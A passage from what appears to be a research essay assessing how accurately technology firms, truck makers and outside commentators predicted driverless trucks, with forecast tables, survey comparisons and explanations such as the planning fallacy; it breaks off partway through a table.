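The writer attributed the change to a crash on 18 March 2018, when an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. A fatal Tesla crash followed five days later. These crashes probably did make companies and reporters more careful, but their timing doesn't match the headlines well, because two of the three gloomy ones appeared six and nine months after Herzberg's death. A search for a handful of headlines also doesn't measure coverage as a whole, and Yang was still drawing coverage for his warnings throughout 2019.

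Two other causes fit the timing better. The first is that executives had become less confident in public. In April 2019 Jim Hackett, then Ford's chief executive, said, "We overestimated the arrival of autonomous vehicles," while Elon Musk was almost alone in still promising a million robotaxis within a year or so. Journalists who took their dates from companies would have become more cautious as the companies did. The second is that the job-loss estimates drew criticism that summer. FleetOwner's *Fewer drivers risk losing jobs over truck automation, study says* (2019) reported that Gittleman and Monaco had concluded that media accounts of the imminent loss of millions of jobs were overstated, and that Monaco blamed the media for hyping drivers' fears.

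Press estimates of the trucking jobs at risk later came down. In 2020 the CBS programme *60 Minutes* warned that automation could disrupt "hundreds of thousands" of trucking jobs, according to Slashdot's *Are We Ready for Driverless Trucks?*. That is the same order of magnitude as the academic estimates. Business Insider's forecasts for cars changed even more sharply. In 2016 it expected 10 million self-driving cars within four years, and in 2020 it reported that total autonomy could be "decades" away, as Gizmodo Australia pointed out.

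*An acceptance divergence* (Marques dos Santos, Duboz and colleagues, 2022) measured the tone of news coverage of driverless cars, but its findings don't settle the question for trucks. The study used a program trained to label text as positive, negative or neutral on 19,540 articles published in the European Union and Britain between March and November 2019, and found that negative sentiment was prevalent. The program scored only about 70% on a standard test of accuracy. Because the articles cover only nine months, the study can't show whether coverage was more positive before the crash.

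*YouTube AV 50K* (2018) covers the crash, but its data are viewers' comments on videos about autonomous vehicles. Software scored how positive each comment was. The scores peaked in February 2018, fell sharply in March and had risen again by the summer. If newspaper readers reacted like YouTube viewers, the shock lasted only a few months, which was too short to explain a change that became visible in 2019.

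### An economist reviews his own mistake

Few of these writers publicly revisited their forecasts. The Australian economist John Quiggin did, though his forecasts were about self-driving vehicles in general. He had written enthusiastic blog posts about them a few years earlier, and many of his readers had objected that he was going too fast. On 9 December 2021, in *Getting it wrong on self-driving vehicles*, Quiggin (2021) agreed with them and called his enthusiasm "massively premature".

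He gave three reasons. For years he had argued that computing was advancing quickly while transport stood still, and when self-driving cars succeeded in desert trials he overcorrected and decided that computing had finally transformed transport. The trials had solved "only the easiest part of the problem". He also wanted the cars to come, because he disliked driving and was approaching the age at which people give it up. And he tended to defend his positions stubbornly, which made for good arguments on a blog but made him slow to listen to his critics.

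The first of these mistakes is the easiest to find in other writers' work. Santens drew the same kind of conclusion from the Inspiration Truck, and VanderMey and Rapp drew it from one beer delivery. Wishful thinking is harder to detect, although Santens and Yang were each promoting a policy that would seem more urgent if driverless trucks were coming soon.

Quiggin's correction may have been a little too pessimistic, at least about highways. Thirteen days after he posted it, TuSimple made its Arizona run with no one in the cab. But he was judging his old forecasts and did not give a new date.

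## Which group came closest?

Trucking executives and outside commentators predicted the first paid driverless service about equally well. They typically missed by a little over two years, compared with more than five for the companies building the technology. Only the technology companies gave dates for the first empty-cab run, and those dates were typically a year too early. Nobody can rank the groups on fleets of thousands yet, because most of the predicted dates are still to come.

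### The dated forecasts side by side

The table lists the forecasts from 2014 to 2020 that gave a date or a number of years for driverless trucks on the highway. It leaves out platoons, trucks with drivers, job counts and scenarios. It also leaves out GAO's "5 to 10 years", which came from a mix of groups, and Santens's "massive disruption", which doesn't match any of the events closely.

Scoring so many different wordings takes a few rules:

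- A single year counts to its last day, a range counts at its midpoint, and "at least ten years" counts as ten. The AI researchers' 2027 counts as a wait of 11 years.
- If the month of a forecast is unknown, it counts as the middle of the year.
- A promise of paid service comes true when any company runs one, so the clock stops at Aurora's launch in April 2025. This is generous to the start-ups that closed, and to Daimler, which does not plan to launch until 2027.
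- A promise of an empty-cab run is scored against the company's own run.

| Group | Forecaster | Said | Named | Event | Slip (years) | Stretch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | Seltz-Axmacher, Starsky | Feb 2017 | 2017 | Empty-cab run | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| Technology | Price, TuSimple | Dec 2017 | 2020 | Empty-cab run | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Technology | Lu, TuSimple | Oct 2019 | 2021 | Empty-cab run | 0 | 1.0 |
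| Technology | Ron, Otto | 8 Aug 2016 | Aug 2018 | Paid service | 6.7 | 4.4 |
| Technology | Ron, Otto | 19 Aug 2016 | Early 2017 | Paid service | 8.1 | About 15 |
| Technology | Seltz-Axmacher, Starsky | Feb 2017 | 2017 | Paid service | 7.3 | 9.7 |
| Technology | Rodrigues, Embark | Feb 2017 | Before Feb 2022 | Paid service | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| Technology | Ron, Otto | Mar 2017 | By Mar 2027 | Paid service | −1.9 | 0.8 |
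| Technology | TuSimple | Sept 2017 | 2019 | Paid service | 5.3 | 3.3 |
| Technology | Price, TuSimple | Dec 2017 | 2020 | Paid service | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| Trucking | Holmström, Volvo | May 2017 | 2022–2027 | Paid service | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Trucking | Lundstedt, Volvo | Nov 2017 | After Nov 2027 | Paid service | −2.5 | 0.7 |
| Trucking | Daum, Daimler | June 2018 | June 2023 or later | Paid service | 1.8 | 1.4 |
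| Trucking | Daimler | Jan 2019 | By Jan 2029 | Paid service | −3.7 | 0.6 |
| Outside | Conference experts | 2014 | 2020 | Paid service | 4.3 | 1.7 |
| Outside | Roland Berger | Jan 2015 | Jan 2025 or later | Paid service | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Outside | PwC | 2015 | 2020–2025 | Paid service | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Outside | ERTRAC | 2015 | About 2022 | Paid service | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Outside | International Transport Forum | 2015 | Before 2030 | Paid service | −4.7 | 0.7 |
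| Outside | McKinsey | May 2016 | May 2026 | Paid service | −1.1 | 0.9 |
| Outside | Frisoni and colleagues | 2016 | 2035 or later | Paid service | −9.7 | 0.5 |
| Outside | AI researchers | 2016 | 2027 | Paid service | −2.2 | 0.8 |
| Outside | Los Angeles Times | Sept 2016 | By Sept 2026 | Paid service | −1.4 | 0.9 |
| Outside | MIT Technology Review | Feb 2017 | 2022–2027 | Paid service | 0.7 | 1.1 |
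| Outside | VentureBeat | 2017 | 2020 | Paid service | 4.3 | 2.2 |
| Outside | McKinsey | 2018 | 2025–2027 | Paid service | −1.2 | 0.9 |
| Outside | Yang | Early 2019 | 2025–2029 | Paid service | −1.8 | 0.8 |
| Technology | Starsky | June 2019 | 2020 | 25 driverless trucks | At least 5 | At least 4.2 |
| Technology | TuSimple | Aug 2019 | 2021 | 1,500 trucks, if driverless | At least 4.9 | At least 3.1 |
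| Outside | Santens | May 2015 | 2025 | Roads full of driverless trucks | At least 0.9 | At least 1.1 |
| Technology | Ron, Otto | Mar 2017 | By Mar 2027 | Driverless trucks common nationwide | Open | Open |
| Technology | Rodrigues, Embark | 2019 | 2029–2034 | Wide deployment | Open | Open |
| Outside | Leonard and colleagues, MIT | July 2020 | 2030 or later | Wide use | Open | Open |
| Technology | Price, TuSimple | Oct 2019 | 2023 | Factory-built trucks | At least 2.9 | At least 1.7 |
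| Trucking | Navistar, with TuSimple | 2020 | 2024 | Factory-built trucks | At least 1.9 | At least 1.4 |

### The ranking depends on the event

Only paid service has enough forecasts to compare all three groups. The table below gives each group's median slip, which shows whether its forecasts leaned early or late, and its median miss, which ignores direction. For the median miss, a forecast two years early and one two years late both count as misses of two years.

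| Group | Forecasts | Median slip | Median miss | Median stretch | Median miss without the boldest claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology insiders | 7 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 3.3 | 4.8 |
| Trucking insiders | 4 | −1.0 | 2.2 | 0.9 | 2.5 |
| Outside commentators | 13 | −1.1 | 2.2 | 0.9 | 2.0 |

Dropping each group's boldest claim, meaning the one with the largest stretch (Ron's of 19 August 2016, Daum's and VentureBeat's), does not change the main result. The technology insiders still miss by more than twice as much as the outside commentators, and the trucking insiders' miss is still close to the outsiders'.

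Changing the other rules makes little difference either. Counting paid service from July 2026, when Aurora's trucks first ran without an observer, makes the median misses about 6.5 years for technology insiders, 2.1 for trucking insiders and 2.0 for outsiders. Ron made three of the seven technology forecasts, but using only each company's first forecast raises that group's median slip to 6.0 years. Scoring every range from its early end gives trucking insiders a median miss of 2.7 years and outsiders 2.3.

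The trucking insiders' figure is much less reliable than the other two because it comes from only four forecasts, all by people at Volvo or Daimler. It also doesn't cover carriers or drivers, who rarely named a year for the first service.

The outsiders' median was good, but their forecasts ranged from more than four years too early to almost ten years too late. Only six of the 13 came within two years of the launch, compared with two of the four trucking forecasts and one of the seven technology forecasts.

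The technology insiders came closest on the first empty-cab run by default, because nobody outside the industry tried to date it. Their three forecasts have a median slip of 1.0 year and a median stretch of 1.3, much better than their results for paid service. But each company was forecasting its own demonstration, which it largely controlled, and we don't know whether outsiders would have done worse.

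Only two of the forecast dates for large fleets have passed, TuSimple's and Santens's, and both forecasts were wrong. No trucking insider in the table gave a date for large fleets. Forecasts of wide use around 2030 or later look safer, and they came from both an outside group at MIT and the head of a start-up. If fleets of thousands arrive in the early 2030s, Rodrigues of Embark will have made one of the better forecasts of large fleets.

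### The one systematic comparison

The most thorough comparison of insiders and outsiders is about passenger cars. Agrawal and colleagues collected 67 timelines from 43 research articles and reports published up to September 2022. They then gathered another 36 from newspapers and press releases, covering the major companies developing automated cars in the United States. They found that no timeline for mass deployment had been met, whether it came from companies, researchers or government.

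The companies expected shorter waits than the researchers did. The median wait in the research literature was 6 years, excluding old schemes for automated highways. In the company statements it was 4.5 years for private cars, 3.5 for taxis and deliveries, and 1.5 for the technology alone. Agrawal and colleagues count 23 of the 36 company dates as missed by September 2022, when nearly all the others were still in the future.

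The two groups were often forecasting different things, so a shorter predicted wait isn't always evidence of a worse forecast. The research literature included eight forecasts of when people could buy or use a Level 5 car, which can drive anywhere, and their median wait was 13 years. The median was 5 years across seven forecasts for Level 4 cars, and 4 years across nine forecasts that didn't separate Level 4 from Level 5. The two shorter medians are close to the waits companies gave for private cars, so much of the gap between researchers and companies may come from researchers asking about a harder goal.

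Tesla also accounts for a lot of the industry's optimism. It made six of the 36 company forecasts, including four of the six behind the 1.5-year median. Without Tesla's six, the industry's overall median wait rises from 4 years to 5, which halves its distance from the researchers' 6 years. So dropping the boldest claims matters more for cars than for trucks.

The researchers look less cautious in their forecasts of how many cars would be automated. Despite being outside the industry, they also expected the technology to spread too quickly. Most of their estimates put automated vehicles at 10–25% of all vehicles by 2030, and Arbib and Seba predicted in 2017 that fully self-driving vehicles would account for 95% of use by 2031. At the end of 2026, driverless cars were still mostly taxis in a limited number of cities. The World Economic Forum's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) noted that early forecasts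 had put mass adoption in the 2020s, and projected a more gradual path.

The study excluded trucking because trucks face different obstacles. Agrawal and colleagues chose the company sample by hand and warned that it might be biased. Their evidence stops in September 2022, before Waymo's largest expansions, and some forecasts still pending then may have come true since. The study supports the finding that companies were more optimistic than researchers, but it can't show how much truck developers differed from other forecasters.

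### Did insiders get better?

McKinsey has asked people in the industry three times when they expect autonomous vehicles to arrive, so its surveys are the best available test of whether insiders learned from their mistakes. In 2021 it surveyed 75 executives from carmakers, suppliers, transport firms and software companies. McKinsey's *What's next for autonomous vehicles?* reports that they expected hub-to-hub trucks to be commercially available "in 2026 or later". Aurora launched eight months before 2026 began and removed its observer in 2026.

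That was a much better forecast than any start-up's promise of paid service in 2016 or 2017, apart from Ron's ten-year one. It was also better than the late 2023 date that Aurora itself gave that summer. Some caution is needed, though, because "or later" has no upper limit, so the forecast could only have been wrong by being too late, which it was by a few months.

The same executives were too optimistic about private cars. They expected the first Level 4 systems for highway driving by 2024 or 2025, but no carmaker had one on sale by the end of 2025. People from start-ups were more optimistic than those from older companies.

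In later surveys, most expected dates moved back almost as quickly as time passed. McKinsey's *Autonomous vehicles moving forward* reported that timelines slipped by two to three years between 2021 and summer 2023, so the industry expected to wait at least as long as before. It put viable "fully autonomous trucking" at 2028 to 2031. McKinsey's *Where to next?* found a further slip of one to two years and moved the date for trucking from 2031 to 2032. McKinsey surveyed 91 decision-makers for that report in January 2025, about 18 months after the previous round, according to the mobility news site Movemnt. The expected wait for trucks therefore fell by only about six months.

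Three months after that survey, Aurora hauled its first driverless loads. This doesn't contradict the survey's forecast, because McKinsey uses "fully autonomous" for trucks that need no transfer hubs for most trips and could drive straight between distribution centres. The executives surveyed in 2021 were asked about a simpler service, so the three surveys can't be treated as a single series for trucks. Only the last two covered the same event, and its forecast date has not arrived.

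McKinsey's own projections are still ambitious. McKinsey expects driverless trucks to make up 13% of the heavy trucks on American roads in 2035. Menzies (2025), in *Autonomous truck adoption is expanding, though more slowly than first expected*, puts the number of heavy trucks at about four million, so 13% would be roughly 520,000. If Aurora has 200 trucks at the end of 2026, the number would have to grow about 2.4-fold every year for nine years:

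(520,000 / 200)^(1/9) = 2,600^(1/9) ≈ 2.4

That is far more plausible than the sevenfold yearly growth needed for the International Transport Forum's fast scenarios, but it would still be very fast growth for a product that costs as much as a heavy truck.

By late 2025, some insiders had become careful about both when and where driverless trucks would work. ACT Research, a company that forecasts truck sales, held a panel that November with executives from the carrier J.B. Hunt, the developer Kodiak and the truck maker PACCAR. FleetOwner's *Autonomous trucking advances, but OEM points to gaps before wide deployment* quotes PACCAR's Paul Konasewich saying that some uses may not suit Level 4 trucks "for a very, very long time". Kodiak's Daniel Goff expected the trucks to start on routes that are hard to staff. J.B. Hunt's Josh Hankins still expected to need many new drivers, though he thought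 more of their jobs would be local.

The panel gave no date for wide adoption. The only date that could be checked was Kodiak's plan to start driving on highways in the second half of 2026. As of 1 December, Kodiak could still meet it.

The panellists were also more careful than the magazine that covered them. Heavy Duty Trucking's *ACT Research Explores the Autonomous Trucking Timeline* (2025) introduced their discussion by saying that autonomous trucks were "poised to enter the North American trucking industry en masse", although Aurora had said it would have ten trucks in driverless service by the end of that year.

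Some developers remained vague. At a trade show in May 2026, David Liu, who runs Plus, said driverless trucks would be on the road "in the very, very near future", Transport Topics (2026) reported. By then Aurora had been running them for a year, and Plus was aiming for 2027. Raquel Urtasun, who runs Waabi, was more specific, saying that customers were already willing and that growth was limited by how quickly companies could build the trucks. That claim can be tested against Roush's production in 2027.

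The evidence that insiders' forecasts improved is mixed. They were better at predicting when the first service would start once it was a few years away, as Aurora's dates show. They have not yet shown that they can predict when the next stage will come, and their forecasts of it keep changing.

### The forecasts nobody published

The comparison includes only public forecasts with a specific year. People who thought driverless trucks were impossible, or too far away to matter, had little reason to name a year. Rotz of Daimler, the carriers' lobby and its research institute all expressed doubts without naming one, so they are not in the table. Their absence makes the trucking insiders look more accurate than they may have been.

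A few more sceptics could have changed the result. If four trucking insiders had named dates after about 2032, the group's median miss would be about as large as the technology insiders', but in the opposite direction. Such sceptics were apparently not rare. Tech.co's *65% of Freight Pros Expect Self-Driving Trucks on US Roads by 2050* (2025) implies that about a third of the freight professionals surveyed did not expect self-driving trucks even by 2050, although Aurora's were already carrying loads between Dallas and Houston. Some may have been thinking of trucks across the whole country, but any who meant self-driving trucks of any kind were already wrong when they answered.

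News coverage has the opposite bias. A start-up that promises driverless trucks within a year makes a better story than one that declines to give a date, so Otto's promises were easy to find, while Kodiak's early silence left no forecast to score. Search methods can add to this bias. Agrawal and colleagues searched for company forecasts using terms such as "deployment", "timeline" and "commercially available", which would mostly find companies that wanted to talk about a launch.

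The more careful forecasts may also be available only to paying customers. ACT Research's *Autonomous Market Report & Forecast* (2025), which predicts adoption through 2040, costs $9,750. Companies planning to buy trucks could pay for it, while everyone else saw the press releases. If so, comparing public statements would underrate the industry's private judgement, though no one can tell by how much without seeing the paid forecasts.

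Late forecasts can also be right by luck. One test of skill is whether a group did better than someone who knew nothing about trucks and always answered "ten years from now." On the dates of the 13 outside forecasts, that answer would have had a median miss of 1.2 years, better than the outsiders' 2.2. On the dates of the technology forecasts, it would have missed by 1.8 years instead of 5.3. Only the trucking insiders did better than the ten-year answer, with a median miss of 2.2 years compared with its 2.8, and they made just four forecasts.

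The ten-year answer looks so good partly because we know when Aurora launched. Agrawal and colleagues quote the technology researcher Jameson Wetmore, who observed that for 50 years somebody had always said self-driving vehicles were 20 years away. Guessing 20 years on the dates of the outside forecasts would have given a median miss of about 11 years. Nothing in 2016 showed that ten years was a better guess, so the outsiders may have done better partly because "a decade" was the usual way to say "not soon".

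## Why did people with inside knowledge miss?

The developers' main mistake was treating a good demonstration as a sign that a service was close. Investors and reporters encouraged the mistake, but people with nothing to sell also made it. Truck makers were similarly overconfident about their own products, though rarely about other companies' driverless trucks.

### From demonstration to product

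Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 about a ride that a friend at what is now Waymo gave him around Palo Alto in about 2014. The car drove perfectly, and Karpathy thought the product was very close. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public about six years after that ride.

Karpathy thinks what he calls the "demo-to-product gap" is widest where failures have serious consequences. He describes closing it as a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has its first nine, one that works 99% of the time has its second, and each further nine takes about as much work as the last. In his five years at Tesla, his team got through two or three nines.

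Some arithmetic shows why a demonstration says so little about a service. Suppose a truck makes a dangerous mistake once every 1,000 miles on average. Its chance of completing a 120-mile trip like Otto's beer delivery without one is:

(1 − 1/1,000)^120 ≈ 0.89

The demonstration would succeed almost nine times in ten. But over 100,000 miles, about a year of normal trucking, the same truck would make about 100 dangerous mistakes. Patel put the human rate at about one in 400,000 miles, so the truck would have to become 400 times more reliable to match that. This means going from three nines of reliability per mile to about 5.6. If Karpathy is right that each nine takes the same amount of work, only a little over half the work is done when the truck can perform well in a demonstration.

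Stefan Seltz-Axmacher, who ran Starsky Robotics, thought the gap was much wider. He estimated that going from "sometimes working" to statistically reliable takes 10 to 1,000 times more work, according to FreightWaves' *What autonomous truck startups can learn from Starsky's failure*. He told Park that Starsky would probably have needed another couple of years to run all day, every day on the short stretch of Florida highway where it made its empty-cab run.

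Each extra nine of reliability may be harder to reach than the last because developers have to find rare situations before they can deal with them. A situation that comes up every 100,000 miles takes ten times as much driving to find as one that comes up every 10,000. Jungblut and colleagues point out that test data will always cover only a small part of the traffic and weather a vehicle could meet, and question whether more data can ever be enough. Ordinary driving also requires hard judgements. Seltz-Axmacher's examples were whether to slow down or speed up for a merging car, and how an oncoming car will react when a truck makes a wide left turn.

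### Proving safety, and building the truck

Even a developer whose trucks were safe enough would have struggled to prove it. Human drivers have an injury crash about every 65,000 hours, or 3.9 million miles at 60 miles an hour. Under the statistical "rule of three", the highest plausible crash rate, at 95% confidence, is three divided by the miles driven without a crash. A developer would therefore need about 12 million miles without an injury crash to show that its trucks were at least as safe as human drivers.

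Aurora had 440,000 driverless miles by June 2026. At 40,000 miles a month, reaching 12 million would take about 24 years. With 200 trucks each driving 200,000 miles a year, it would take less than four months. A company can get statistical proof quickly only once it has the large fleet that the proof is supposed to justify. Aurora relied on safety cases instead, each of which took years to write.

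The trucks themselves also caused delays. In an ordinary truck, the driver is the backup if the power steering or the main brake system fails. A driverless truck needs a second set of controls and a second power supply, which truck makers have to design into the vehicle. Daimler did not commit serious money to Level 4 trucks until January 2019, when Starsky's first deadline had already passed and TuSimple's was months away. Hardware was still holding companies back in 2025, when PACCAR objected to prototype parts in Aurora's trucks and Waabi postponed its launch to wait for a Volvo truck with backup systems.

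Software companies could easily have underestimated the hardware problem, but they had less excuse for missing the other problems. The psychologist Gary Marcus says in Communications of the ACM that he stressed the problem of unusual situations, or "edge cases", in a 2016 interview. Steven Shladover published his argument about proving safety the same year. Alex Rodrigues of Embark knew in 2017 that his company had millions of miles of testing ahead of it, yet he forecast commercial use well within a decade. The technical difficulties explain why the trucks were late, but not why people who knew about those difficulties named early dates.

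### Starsky's closing essay

When Seltz-Axmacher announced on 19 March 2020 that Starsky was closing, he gave a rare public account of how such a company fails. Starsky had planned to rely on remote drivers. He argued that its rivals, which had no such plan, were trying to replace human judgement with machine learning that was not good enough. He expected the technology to level off at about Level 3, and concluded that "no one should be betting a business on safe AI" decisions.

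His second complaint was that investors could not see safety work. Starsky published a technical safety assessment in December 2018 and offered it to a reporter, who wrote mostly about the remote driving. A month later, Seltz-Axmacher met his heads of safety and public relations to discuss how to make safety exciting enough for the press, but he wrote that they never found a way. He said Starsky had put the chance of a fatal accident on its empty-cab run at one in a million, but investors had no way to check that figure and, he wrote, "expect founders to lie to them." A competitor's truck that could sometimes change lanes by itself impressed them more.

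Investors also disliked Starsky's business model. Starsky wanted to haul freight itself so that it could choose the easiest routes and have its trucks wait out bad weather at rest stops. But trucking doesn't have the high margins of software, and Seltz-Axmacher learned that venture capitalists would rather back a $1 billion business with a 90% profit margin than a $5 billion business with a 50% margin, even though the larger business would earn $2.5 billion a year and the smaller one $0.9 billion.

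Trucking companies were a less serious obstacle, although Heavy Duty Trucking's *Starsky Robotics Takes its Final Bow* (2020) quotes him saying they "aren’t great technology customers". He told Park that fleets rarely bought software but badly wanted a solution to the driver shortage, and that Starsky would have had plenty of customers if its trucks had worked. He also rejected the common excuse that regulators were in the way, since several states already allowed driverless trucks.

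Seltz-Axmacher had his own interests, since his company had just failed and he still believed in its approach. Brad Templeton, a software entrepreneur who writes about self-driving cars, discussed the closure in *Starsky Robotics is very open about why their robotruck company died* (2020). He had advised Starsky before it started. Transport Topics' *Starsky Robotics Founder Discusses Future of Autonomous Trucking* reported that Mike Ramsey, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, doubted that remote driving would suit long-distance trucks, because a delayed or lost signal could leave a truck without a driver.

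The forecasts Seltz-Axmacher made in 2020 have a mixed record:

| What he expected | What happened |
|---|---|
| Rivals would lose momentum over the next two years | TuSimple, Embark and Aurora all went public in 2021, and the slump came afterwards |
| A few years with almost no investment would follow | Embark, Waymo's truck programme and TuSimple's US business all ended in 2023, but Aurora raised about $820 million that July |
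| The next empty-cab highway test would come in about five years | TuSimple made one after 21 months |
| Without remote drivers, developers might need decades more work | Aurora began paid service without them about five years later |
| Someone could build a driverless truck by concentrating on limited uses | Aurora started on one Texas highway |

He was too pessimistic about the next test by more than three years, a stretch of about 0.35. Three years earlier, he had been too optimistic about his own empty-cab run, with a stretch of 2.7. He had learned how hard the work was, then overestimated how long it would take better-funded companies. But he was right about how companies would start. Aurora chose its first route because it was manageable. It still had large losses in 2026, so his warning about betting a business on the technology is not yet refuted.

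In a later podcast episode, Ride AI's *Lessons from V1 AV (with Stefan Seltz-Axmacher)*, Seltz-Axmacher again blamed overconfidence in machine learning. By then he was running a company that makes navigation software for off-road vehicles.

### Money, rivals and dates

Promising driverless trucks by an early date could help a company raise money. A company would announce a date or a demonstration, reporters would cover it, and investors would read the coverage and put money in. The company or a rival then had to announce something bolder to attract the next investor. Seltz-Axmacher described part of this cycle from the inside, and the rest is visible in the funding figures.

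In 2016, General Motors bought Cruise Automation, a self-driving car start-up with 40 employees, in a deal valued at $1 billion, or $25 million per employee. That August, Uber bought seven-month-old Otto in a deal that Fortune put at $680 million. Seltz-Axmacher told Transport Topics that the Cruise deal left the market "obsessed with the idea" that a team of about 30 people could build a car that drives itself everywhere. He estimated that the whole industry had spent at least $70 billion by 2020, and Ramsey put the total at about $100 billion.

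WeWork's failed attempt to go public in 2019 and the weak share prices of Uber and Lyft made investors wary of technology companies. Seltz-Axmacher observed that investors who lose interest in one company generally lose interest in the whole field. Crowe (2020), in *Starsky Robotics co-founder on self-driving truck shutdown*, reported that a $20 million funding round for Starsky collapsed in November 2019. The company closed four months later. Seltz-Axmacher also blamed Starsky's own over-optimistic projections, which had worn out investors' patience.

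Investors returned in 2021, when Embark went public, but the company had lost more than 98% of its value by the time it was sold in 2023. In December 2024, General Motors ended the robotaxi business of Cruise, which had once been worth $30 billion.

However, bold dates didn't reliably bring in money. FreightWaves, citing the database Crunchbase, gave the totals that four truck start-ups had raised by March 2020:

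| Company | Raised by March 2020 |
|---|---|
| TuSimple | About $298 million |
| Plus | About $200 million |
| Ike | $52 million |
| Starsky | $20.3 million |

Starsky made the boldest dated promise of the four, to take drivers out of some trucks by the end of 2017, and it raised the least money. Waymo never gave a date for its trucks, yet in March 2020 it raised $2.25 billion from outside investors for its taxis and trucks together. Investors seem to have cared more about impressive technology, famous engineers and the size of the market than about promised dates.

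Dates also helped companies answer their rivals. In 2016, Anthony Levandowski of Otto told Uber's chief executive that he saw self-driving vehicles as a race they had to win, according to text messages revealed in Waymo's lawsuit against Uber. It is harder to show that dates helped with hiring, although the price GM paid for Cruise suggests that qualified engineers were scarce.

#### Did insiders believe their own dates?

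Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, thinks most people in the field were not wildly optimistic in private. In *Self driving car bets*, he recalls that almost everyone he asked thought a 50% chance of self-driving cars being ready by 2023 was too high, and the three who worked on self-driving cars thought that estimate was crazy. He attributes the impression of optimism to high company valuations, vague headlines and Elon Musk.

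He is right that a valuation is weak evidence about dates. Ignoring the time it takes, an investor who thinks a truck company has a 10% chance of being worth $50 billion can reasonably value it at $5 billion while expecting it to fail. But three people are a small sample, and Christiano was writing from memory after the optimists had lost.

Other evidence suggests that some insiders did believe the dates. According to internal documents from Waymo's lawsuit, which TechCrunch reported on in 2019, Uber planned in 2016 to have 75,000 self-driving vehicles on the road by 2019 and to do without safety drivers by 2020. These plans were for taxis, not trucks. Uber made them for internal use, so it had no reason to impress reporters with them, though they could still have impressed the executives who controlled the budget.

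Securities filings would be useful to compare with public promises, because companies can be sued for misleading investors in them and so tend to word them more carefully. But Otto, Starsky, Embark and TuSimple were all private when they made their promises of 2016 to 2019, so they have no stock market filings from that time. Uber did file one in April 2019, before selling shares. It expected a "long period of hybrid autonomy", with human drivers continuing to carry most passengers. That was far more cautious than its 2016 plans, but by then Uber had closed its truck programme and one of its test cars had killed a pedestrian, so the company may have changed its mind.

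Aurora and Embark went public in 2021 by merging with listed shell companies. At the time, companies that took this route felt freer to publish forecasts than in an ordinary share sale. Aurora told investors that it would launch in late 2023, while the industry executives McKinsey surveyed in 2021 expected hub-to-hub trucks in 2026 or later. McKinsey published only the executives' combined answers, so no company's reputation or share price depended on them. The executives' greater caution is consistent with the idea that incentives led companies to give earlier dates in public.

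The survey is weak evidence, though, because the same executives were too optimistic about private cars. Incentives also can't explain the errors of people who had nothing to gain. Quiggin, the economist who reviewed his own mistake in 2021, made his optimistic forecasts as a blogger. And some cautious forecasts came from people with a financial interest in driverless trucks, including Don Burnette of Kodiak.

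### Planning from the inside

The planning fallacy is the tendency to underestimate how long one's own project will take, even when one knows that similar projects ran late. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named it in 1979. In a 1994 study, Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked psychology students when they would finish their theses. The students had no investors to please with an early date, but they took 55 days on average, about 1.6 times the 34 they had predicted.

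People commit the planning fallacy because they add up only the steps they can think of, and the steps they leave out usually cause the delay. Otto planned for a kit that would drive trucks on highways, but did not account for warning triangles, prototype parts or a truck maker's lawyers.

Reference-class forecasting is meant to correct the error. The forecaster starts with how long similar past projects (the reference class) took, then adjusts for anything unusual about the new project. Bent Flyvbjerg, an expert on large construction projects, developed the method from Kahneman's work.

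Levandowski had an obvious precedent to consider in 2016. He had helped to start Google's self-driving car project in 2009, and seven years later it still had no public service. Lior Ron's forecast that August implied that Otto, a new company, would do in about two and a half years what Google had not done in seven.

Ron could have replied that Otto's task was easier because highways are simpler than cities. Founders can usually find a reason why the closest comparison doesn't apply to them, which makes reference classes hard to use. Highways may have been somewhat quicker, but not by nearly enough for him to meet his predicted date. Waymo took 11 years to get from the start of Google's project to a public taxi service, and Aurora, founded in 2017, took about eight to start hauling driverless loads on the highway. By December 2026, Kodiak had worked on its trucks for more than eight years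 without starting a driverless highway service.

The planning fallacy also predicts that people will be less optimistic about other people's projects, and Buehler and colleagues found this with students. The truck makers are a good test of this. They were too optimistic about their own plans, such as Daimler's Highway Pilot, Volvo's platoons and the truck Navistar planned with TuSimple for 2024. When they discussed driverless trucks as something the industry might do one day, their forecasts were about right or too late, as with Martin Lundstedt of Volvo and Derek Rotz of Daimler. The start-ups were forecasting their own projects, and their dates were typically more than five years early.

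Santens and VentureBeat's columnist don't fit this pattern. They were outsiders with no project to plan, but they were also too optimistic. They may have got their optimism from the companies they read about.

### What looked easy

Some of the errors came from how people think about intelligence. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell listed four common fallacies in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), where she cited self-driving cars as an example of failed predictions.

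The first mistake is to assume that progress on a narrow task is progress toward general ability. FreightWaves made it in its 2019 headline describing Daimler as "one step away" from full automation.

The second fallacy Mitchell describes is to assume that what is easy for people is easy for machines. Seltz-Axmacher made the same point to Park using the example of a calculator, which can instantly find the square root of 827,904.6. People see a machine do something they find hard and conclude that it can also do what they find easy, such as driving. He said many of the smartest people in technology believed the trucks worked, while "just about every roboticist" knew how little the trucks did.

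The third fallacy is being misled by the human words used for machines. Calling a system a "driver" or saying it "understands" the road suggests that it has the rest of a driver's abilities. Finally, Mitchell criticises the idea that intelligence is all in the brain. People who treated trucking as a software problem made a version of this mistake, because brakes, tyres and warning triangles turned out to matter as much as the software's decisions.

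These fallacies explain the mistakes of journalists and investors better than those of engineers. Seltz-Axmacher's roboticists did not commit the second one, but he still promised trucks with no one in the cab within ten months.

### Were executives surer than engineers?

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie offered a different explanation in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance. The people who built the guidance systems knew how shaky some of the measurements were, and opponents of the missiles also had doubts. The most confident people were in between, such as managers and military officers who were committed to the missiles but did not do the technical work. MacKenzie called this pattern the certainty trough, because a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work dips in the middle.

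For trucks, the theory predicts that engineers should be less sure than executives, investors and friendly journalists. The main cases are divided:

| Speaker | Distance from the technical work | Position | Fits the theory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnette, Kodiak, 2018–19 | Engineer and founder | Gave no date | Yes |
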